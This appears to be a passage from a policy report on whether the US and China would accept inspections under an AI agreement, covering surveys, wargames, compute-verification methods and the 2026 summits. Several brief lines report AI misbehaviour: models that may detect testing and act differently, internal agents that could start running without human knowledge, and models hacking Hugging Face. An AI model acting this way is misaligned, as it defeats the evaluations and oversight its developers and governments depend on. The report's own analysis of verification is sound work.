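There is much less evidence from China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a survey that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Across the sample, people with high incomes, good education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. Officials usually come from this group, so polls of the general public may overstate how cautious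 governments are. The Chinese preference for national rules could come from a belief that AI will be decisive, but it could equally come from attachment to sovereignty or trust in the government.

### How people interpret a rival's concessions

Even a government that wants an agreement has to judge whether its rival is sincere. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested the theory that a rival can reassure everyone by making a concession that requires it to give up a lot. In two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so such concessions widened the disagreement.

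Prior beliefs can strongly affect how people interpret an offer. For example, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants arms control for AI partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". Someone who believes this would see a Chinese proposal for limits as a sign of danger. The belief could be correct, but its holder would distrust a sincere proposal as much as a deceptive one.

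Governments usually make such judgments in groups, which may be slower to change their minds than individuals. In an experiment that Kertzer describes, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and adjusted their views less when they received new information. A committee that starts out convinced that a rival will race for AI at any cost might therefore be slow to notice that the rival has become willing to stop. However, the experiment measured beliefs about resolve, and a determined rival can still keep its promises.

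Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States to test whether considering the other side's point of view makes people less suspicious, as diplomats often hope. The effect depended on what people already believed, and taking the other side's perspective could make them favour escalation as well as restraint. Abbe (2026) also discusses the risks of perspective-taking in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other. An official who tries to see AI from a rival's position may conclude that the rival is frightened, or that it plans to use its lead to dominate everyone else.

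States that are ahead may also feel more threatened than their power seems to justify. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which a stronger sense of national power made people perceive greater threats. A survey of Russian elites and documents from American officials during the Cold War showed a similar pattern. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition. If this applies to AI, a state in the lead could be confident of winning and still fear its rival, and might then demand to inspect that rival while refusing inspections itself.

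Political leaders also have to consider how voters will react to a concession. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that leaders with a reputation for favouring force can make peace with less political damage. In one of their experiments, 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Some read that the president was a hawk and others that he was a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left the policy unchanged.

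Conciliation increased disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points and of the hawkish one by only 12. When Mattes and Weeks then told respondents that China had responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove still lost support. Respondents had more confidence that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk. A president known for wanting to beat China in AI might therefore win Americans' support for an inspection agreement more easily than one known for favouring cooperation. But voters may judge a troop withdrawal, which a later president can reverse, differently from inspections that permanently reveal secrets.

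Chinese public opinion may be open to similar persuasion. During the trade war with the United States, Quek looked for ways to describe de-escalation that would make Chinese citizens feel their country was winning. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, some descriptions reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for backing down. But when the United States described the outcome in the same way, it could undermine the Chinese government's efforts, even if the United States was the one backing down. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on the terms of an AI inspection but describe the agreement in ways that make it harder for each other to defend at home.

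### Simulated AI races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and research projects, some of them secret, as they race to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. At the end, a roll of the dice usually decides whether the AI is safe.

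At least 39 sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Eight sessions took place online and the rest mainly in Britain, the United States and continental Europe, with none in China. Players on the Chinese team tended to take safety seriously and act more consistently than those on the American team. Since most players were American or European, this mainly shows how Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

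Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the person running the game could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder the more effort the teams had put into verification, but usually at least one team with large research resources cheated anyway. Players nevertheless rarely prioritized audits of AI laboratories. They may not have wanted verification, but each team could also take only two policy actions per turn, so choosing an audit meant giving up another action.

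In quite a few games, the team in second place launched a cyber or military attack to stop the front-runner from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state in this position may see its rival's AI as a threat to its own existence. They conclude that a good outcome often required an agreement to let states with opposing political systems keep their autonomy. The other side would need unprecedented access to the winner's most sensitive technology to confirm that its AI would respect those terms. Such an agreement resembles the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest propose, although the players had to negotiate theirs under the pressure of a race.

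Games tended to go better when players recognised the danger early and agreed on rigorous verification before the final turns. Some teams paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no team delayed deploying a finished system over safety worries, although almost every session offered that choice. In the games, an American election that moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and agreements. Vaynman, by contrast, argues that political upheaval can make agreements between adversaries possible.

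The game's designers decided much of this in advance. They set the conditions for victory, made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and created the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risks. Three of them also ran the sessions, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions, so the study's claims about what happened "often" or "usually" rely partly on memory. Even within the game, the winner-take-all belief was frequently wrong, because several teams often completed advanced AI on the same turn.

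### Advice to an imaginary president

The American research organisation RAND runs exercises in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. Girven reports 52 sessions covering nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders among the players. Each session lasts about two hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario. It begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants discuss what these events mean and advise the president on how to respond.

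Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive policies and were more willing to consider steps that would speed up American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind China recommended seeking an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant giving up some American advantage. Predd and colleagues add that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. Better evidence on this might therefore have changed some of their recommendations.

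This exercise provides the most direct support for the idea that the winner-take-all belief makes officials less cooperative, but the evidence is still weak. Participants brought their own beliefs to the exercise, so those who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to expect a decisive advantage and to favour aggressive policies. The exercise also opens with an alarming report about China. An understanding with Beijing need not include inspections. The published findings concern only advice to the American side, so they cannot show whether a real Chinese government would have offered or accepted anything.

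### An experiment that would test the belief

A direct test would randomly assign participants to read one of two expert assessments of what an AI lead is worth. Half would read that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals permanently, and half that its rivals would catch up within a few years. Researchers would then show everyone the same agreement to limit AI and ask separately whether they wanted the limit, whether they would accept foreign inspectors at home and whether they would insist on sending inspectors abroad. A single question about support for verification would miss cases like Nixon's, in which a government demands inspections because it expects its rival to refuse.

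The experiment should also vary who is ahead, what inspectors could learn and how quickly they would detect cheating. The pattern of answers would then help to explain any refusals:

| When belief in a decisive lead makes people refuse inspectors | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|
| Only when inspectors could learn technical secrets | They fear a leak |
| Only when their own country is ahead | They expect to win without a deal |
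| Only when inspectors might take months to notice cheating | They fear that a cheater would win before anyone could respond |
| Under all these conditions | They want to keep the chance of winning, or distrust any agreement |

An experiment testing whether belief in decisive AI advantage reduces acceptance of verification would need many participants. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in acceptance from 50 to 40 per cent requires about 385 people in each of two groups. If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had divided their 111 practitioners in half, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 27 points or more. Testing whether the belief reduces acceptance by ten points more when inspectors can learn secrets would take about 3,100 people. Researchers would probably have to rely on large samples of the American and Chinese publics, with a smaller group of officials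 as a check. They should also ask participants afterwards what they think a lead is worth, because people with firm views may ignore the assessment they read.

Participants would lose nothing by telling a researcher that they accept inspections, but in a game played for money, accepting them could lose a team money. Two teams would compete for a prize, and a team that admitted inspectors would have to show its rival part of its strategy. In some games the winner would take the whole prize, and in others only slightly more than half. If teams refused inspectors more often when the winner took everything, that would show that higher stakes can make people protect real secrets. But a head of government would be risking the country's security, not just some money.

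## What an inspection of AI development would reveal

Inspectors who check an AI agreement may learn much more than whether a government is keeping it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that governments would want to know where the AI chips are, what they are doing and what the resulting models can do. Each question requires closer access than the one before. The table runs from the most distant form of inspection, satellites, to the closest, evaluators who work inside an AI company.

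| Access | Violation it could detect | Secrets it could leak | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large undeclared data centre | The size and growth of a country's computing power | Laggard, slightly |
| Chip counts and declarations | Missing or undeclared chips | Military sites and chip shortages | Laggard |
| Records of what chips did | Forbidden or oversized training runs | Training methods, military customers, possibly model weights | Leader |
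| Tests of finished models | A dangerous ability or a missing safeguard | How good the model is, and answers that help others imitate it | Leader |
| Staff inside a developer | Hidden projects and neglected safety rules | Nearly anything the staff can see, including research plans | Leader |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The last column is a judgment based on what each side wants to hide. A laggard mainly wants to hide its weakness, which a simple count can expose, while a leader mainly wants to hide how it got ahead, which inspectors would need closer access to learn.

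### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare military technologies on the two dimensions that Katzke and Futerman later applied to AI. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, affects how much access inspectors need. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, affects how much else they learn. The study covers 24 technologies, some of which changed position over time:

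| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants show why both dimensions matter. Peaceful and military plants look much alike, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but did not mention any wider military risk.

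Satellites moved into the dead zone, the worst position, where Vaynman and Volpe also place AI. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Armies and companies had also come to depend on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

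Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, but the superpowers agreed on missile inspections in 1987, so distrust alone can't explain the failure. The Strategic Defense Initiative gave the Reagan administration another reason to avoid limits.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the same problem with AI because the difference between military and civilian systems may lie deep in their code, and that code may also reveal how other weapons or products work. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, partly because states gain little from limiting them. AI might belong in that group, so their data provide less evidence about AI than their theory suggests.

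By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* describes a superintelligence project as easy to recognise and separate from the rest of the economy. The two views partly concern different agreements. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI would have to work out what each system is for, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would only require them to tell large runs from small ones. But they could still learn secrets unrelated to the limit, because data centres mix different kinds of work.

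Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate what others do with AI instead of what they build. Monitors would then look for harmful actions, which requires less access. But a state could respond only after the harm was done, and a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power would consider that too late.

### Data centres and chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. A government loses little by accepting satellite images that its rival would take anyway. Electricity records would reveal more. Chips draw less power when idle, so the records could embarrass a lagging government that has built data centres it cannot fully use.

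To be cautious, Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will learn to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Satellites might then miss some of the sites, and inspectors would have to count chips. Scher and Thiergart consider chip tracking crucial because AI development depends on chips.

A state can easily show inspectors its declared chips, but it would struggle to prove that it has no others. The limited supply of chips helps, because the more chips inspectors account for, the fewer remain for secret work. Even so, a small remainder could matter. If a country had a million chips and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent, 10,000 would still be missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so 10,000 would be enough for a serious violation.

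The most sensitive information in a chip count is the chips' location. Armed forces that depend on AI will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, since the rival could attack or sabotage them. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres in containers that a government could move to undisclosed places while monitoring equipment inside kept working. A country that is behind in AI has more reason to hide how many chips it has. A full count would show how short of chips it was, and might expose suppliers that had helped it evade export controls.

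### Records of what the chips did

Counting chips cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who could read its full records would know, but would also learn the developer's methods and perhaps which military agencies it serves. If the records included the contents of the chips' memory, the inspector could copy the model. Researchers are therefore looking for an equivalent of the missile-factory sensor that would show inspectors only whether the work was allowed.

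The design that Harack and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. While the chips work, equipment produces a short code from their data, called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the code, but different data would produce a different code.
2. The inspectors keep the codes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The developer later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes.
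4. Programs at the neutral centre check whether the work followed the rules. They report the result without showing the data to either government.

The equipment in the first step could be security features that some leading chips already have, or new devices on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach. Devices would record a code and a time for everything that enters or leaves the data centre, so inspectors could later check it against the declared work. The method would help reveal undeclared work, but others would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

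Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take several years to spread. They would also be harder for a rival to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip. A program trained only on the pattern of permitted work detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of tests, usually within a few seconds and without access to the model. But the method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, which a determined state might try to corrupt.

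The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could reduce the problem by looking for alarms that occur on many chips at once. Still, a successful test on one chip running a small model does not show that the method would work in a large data centre.

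Sensors can also leak information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites research on inferring a model's architecture from its chips' electromagnetic emissions. The two sides would therefore need to agree on what each sensor could measure and who could see the raw readings.

Inspectors could also ask a developer to prove how it trained a model. The developer would save copies of the weights during training and record the data it used. Inspectors would then repeat a few segments of the training to see whether they got the same results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this method still requires research. Inspectors would also need a secure place to repeat the training, since they would be using the weights and training data that the developer most wants to protect.

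*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. Governments could start these quickly, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Available now, but cannot reliably show what chips compute |
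| Whistleblowing and interviews | Could begin quickly, with uncertain results |
| Security features in existing chips | Available in some chips, but not yet secure enough against a determined state |
| Network devices | Perhaps months to build, with open questions about cost and scale |
| Power sensors | Tested on a single chip |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs more research |
| New features in future chips | Several years away |

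In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after up to five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same month, likewise predicts that states will be able to get around chip-based and sensor-based verification methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, remains hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

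### Tests of finished models

An agreement might require developers to test whether a model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. If governments ran the test in a neutral data centre, the inspectors could keep their questions secret and the developer could keep its weights secret. The developer would also need assurance that the inspectors' program was not collecting other information. Harack and colleagues call for research on ways to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims.

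Test results could reveal or reduce a developer's lead even if the model's weights stayed secure. They would show a rival how far ahead the developer was, which could make a close race more dangerous. If inspectors could see enough of the model's answers, their government could use those answers to train its own model to imitate the developer's. The leader would lose more than its rivals from both kinds of disclosure.

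Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

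*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares these tests with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. The paper argues that AI has no similar method for detecting harm before it happens.

### Evaluators inside a company

Evaluators with access to a company's staff and internal systems can find problems that tests would miss and that satellite images or chip counts could not reveal. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, gained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale.

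In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

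*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish about safety, but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic had more control under an earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked this METR review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

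A company that cannot veto a report may still want to remove much of its evidence. In November, METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

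METR also had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, though they have to trust METR's judgment of it. Governments could use a similar rule in an AI agreement, with inspectors reporting whether a state had complied and how much of their evidence they had to withhold.

Before the evaluators arrived, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic to be independent, and objected that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. A company's power to withdraw access weakens a safety check, but it also makes it easier for the company to let evaluators in.

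### Why rival states would find this harder

Anthropic's right to remove information from the published report protects its secrets because METR's evaluators are not competitors. They can read about a valuable training method without using it to build a rival model. If the inspectors worked for a rival government, the secret would be lost as soon as they saw it, even if Anthropic could remove it from their report.

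A company and a domestic evaluator can also sign a contract that their country's courts will enforce. Rival states have no such court, so each would have to rely on threats to withdraw from the agreement or retaliate. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a state would probably have to accept inspectors whom its rival had chosen or approved. The state would have reason to fear that some of them were spies, as some were in Iraq.

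Even allied governments rarely get access. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. METR's work shows that outsiders can examine an AI developer closely without stopping its work, but it provides much less evidence that the American and Chinese governments would admit each other's inspectors.

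### Whether a believer in decisive advantage would accept

A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage might still refuse an inspection that leaked very little information. Model weights are large files, so security staff can protect them by limiting how much data leaves a building. But an idea for training models more efficiently may fit in a few sentences. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to train a model, and a leaked idea reduces the computing required by 30 per cent. With the same chips, the rival would finish about three and a half months sooner, about half the seven-month lead that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* attributes to American developers.

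A system that answers only yes or no can also leak such an idea if inspectors can choose their questions freely. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The two governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

They could also delay the checks until the secrets had lost some of their value, but a government that fears a sudden breakthrough needs to detect cheating quickly. The neutral data centre would handle both countries' most valuable AI data, so spies would have a strong reason to attack it. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no real system would protect privacy perfectly.

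The decision depends on what a government would gain from the agreement as well as what it could lose. Let G be the gain, L the loss if the inspection leaked important secrets, and q the chance of such a leak. A government that cares about the average result should accept if

$$q < \frac{G}{L}$$

If an agreement is worth 2 to a government and a leak would set it back 10, it can accept up to a 20 per cent chance of a leak. If it believes a leak would lose it a decisive advantage worth 100, it can accept only 2 per cent. A government that feels sure of winning safely sees little to gain from an agreement and much to lose from a leak, so it would probably refuse even a very good inspection design. But a government that fears losing control of AI, or doubts that it will win, has much more to gain from an agreement. If the agreement were worth 40 to it, it could accept a risk of up to 40 per cent,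 even with 100 at stake.

Espionage may also reduce L. If a rival's spies are already stealing a developer's methods, inspectors can reveal only what the spies have missed. A government that knows its laboratories are insecure therefore has less to lose from inspection, although it may prefer to improve security first.

Engineers can try to reduce q, but a government also has to believe their estimate of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running pilot programmes and having experts try to break the proposed systems. Governments could start both before agreeing on any limits, using data centres that hold no valuable secrets. A cautious leader would still have to decide whether a system that protected unimportant data would also withstand a rival's best spies.

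## What American and Chinese leaders have said and agreed on AI

Pilot inspections need two willing governments. Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026, but neither their governments' statements nor the news reports about the meetings mention inspections. Trump opposed new limits on AI, while Xi called for keeping it under human control. These positions seem to fit the winner-take-all belief, which would lead the country that is ahead to refuse limits and the country that is behind to ask for them. The two governments' decisions about chips and models fit that pattern less well.

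### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

Trump's second administration began by emphasising AI's benefits over its dangers. According to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, two days before it would have taken effect. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of their essay, which they then edited.

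In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. The title suggests a contest with one winner, but the plan mentions China only twice, and Dodge and Hochberg complain that it lacks a geopolitical perspective. That month Trump also ordered officials to promote exports of complete AI packages, from hardware and models to health care and education applications. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the packages would go to allies and partners and have to comply with export controls. Selling AI abroad makes sense for a government that wants other countries to use American products, and that goal is a reason to keep an ordinary commercial lead. Neither the title nor the order shows that officials expected the winner to dominate permanently.

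On 26 July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He called for international cooperation on AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched the organization a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Each government's plan suited its position, because a country with the best technology gains from selling it freely, while one that is catching up gains from arrangements that encourage sharing.

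### Three summits in 2026

The two governments described their meetings differently:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI safety discussed, but not export controls on chips | Agreement to hold talks on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Much the same, with few details |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

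Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two sides discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trade negotiators then took over most of the coordination. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that this would steer the talks towards export controls and model governance.

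In September the Trump administration opposed international AI rules in public while proposing a modest arrangement with China in private. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, American officials urged other countries to avoid new rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before the summit and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

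On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's new term for AI, "exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg sees the contrast as a sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

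The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel the following night. It said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon added that talks could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

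Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

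Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to AsiaOne, he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

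China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control of AI but mentions neither guardrails nor the military agreement that Bessent described. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

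The two governments' statements often differ. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Beijing has not publicly confirmed the military agreement, so the evidence for it is mainly one American official's description.

### What the agreements let each side check

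Bessent wanted to present the talks as a success, but he mentioned only warnings, exchanges of testing methods and human involvement in military decisions. The two governments may still have reached private understandings about inspections.

The dialogue and the incident channel contain no promise to limit AI development, so inspectors would have nothing to check. The two governments have so far avoided having to accept or reject inspectors, so the absence of inspections does not prove that either government refused them.

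The military agreement is the one reported commitment that inspectors could in principle verify, and it would be among the hardest to verify. Whether a person really approved an attack depends on software and procedures inside a country's military command. Satellites cannot observe these, and no government would willingly show them to a rival. Each side may think this doesn't matter, because it wants to keep its own commanders in charge regardless. A promise that both sides would keep without an agreement needs little verification, but it is also weak evidence of what verification they would accept for a promise that required them to give something up.

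Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel or what each government would have to report. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reporting such an incident could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, but would also reveal something about what American models can do. A government that thinks a small lead will decide the future would be most reluctant to report incidents involving its best models, which are the ones its rival has most reason to worry about.

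Exchanging testing methods is a more promising step, though a small one. It reveals how a government examines models but not how well its own models perform. If the two countries ever agree on limits, they will need tests that both consider fair, and they could start developing them without exposing secrets about particular models.

### Whether the leader resists limits and the laggard wants them

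Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. Earlier that month he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This sounds like the winner-take-all belief, but Trump did not say that the losing country could never catch up, and the line could also be a slogan about jobs and prestige.

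The Trump administration's general dislike of regulation could also explain these statements. Stan reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that the administration asked the whole G20, which includes close allies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. A rule for Canada or Italy would not help China win. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed strong regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An official who expects regulation to slow the economy would oppose it whether or not they believed the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others.

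American chip policy is harder to reconcile with a strong winner-take-all belief. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia. If all of them had bought the maximum, they would have acquired about 750,000 chips, whereas researchers who study verification worry about secret projects that use a few thousand. A government certain that a small lead would bring permanent dominance would probably not offer its main rival so much computing power.

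Officials could defend the policy even if they believe they are in a race. Bessent calls the H200 Nvidia's second-tier chip, so American companies would keep access to better ones. Officials may also want Chinese companies to depend on American hardware, or may have used the licences to gain something in trade talks. But the administration was also willing to irritate Beijing three days before a summit, when it imposed the restrictions of 16 November to preserve its advantage in chips. Together, these decisions suggest that American officials value the lead highly but will trade away some of it.

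American officials also disagree with each other. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported divisions over AI policy in September. In November Bessent had to play down differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions. It is therefore risky to treat "the American belief" about AI as a single cause of American policy, because a decision may reflect only which official won an argument.

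China has not acted like a country that is behind and wants everyone to slow down, either. In September 2026 Stan reported that Beijing had dismissed the American AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. According to China's account of the Washington summit, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Preventing misuse could mean stopping criminals from using AI for cyberattacks, which would not restrict either government's own AI development. Keeping AI under "human control" is also compatible with building it as fast as possible.

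The United States leads in AI and resists limits, but China, which trails, has not clearly asked for any. Trump may have been partly right when he claimed that China shared his position. If neither government wants to limit AI development, the lack of inspections is weak evidence of how much either one fears them.

### Whether Chinese leaders expect one winner

The available evidence on Chinese leaders' beliefs comes mostly from outside experts and public statements. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, thinks Beijing increasingly fears powerful AI agents. In this view, American companies might develop systems that are very good at hacking and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. The contributor thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on rules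 about misuse, crisis communication and the escalation of cyberattacks.

The same expert expects Beijing to pursue faster innovation at the same time, because it also sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals. Beijing apparently does not think the race is already lost, though it may still think that someone will eventually win it for good.

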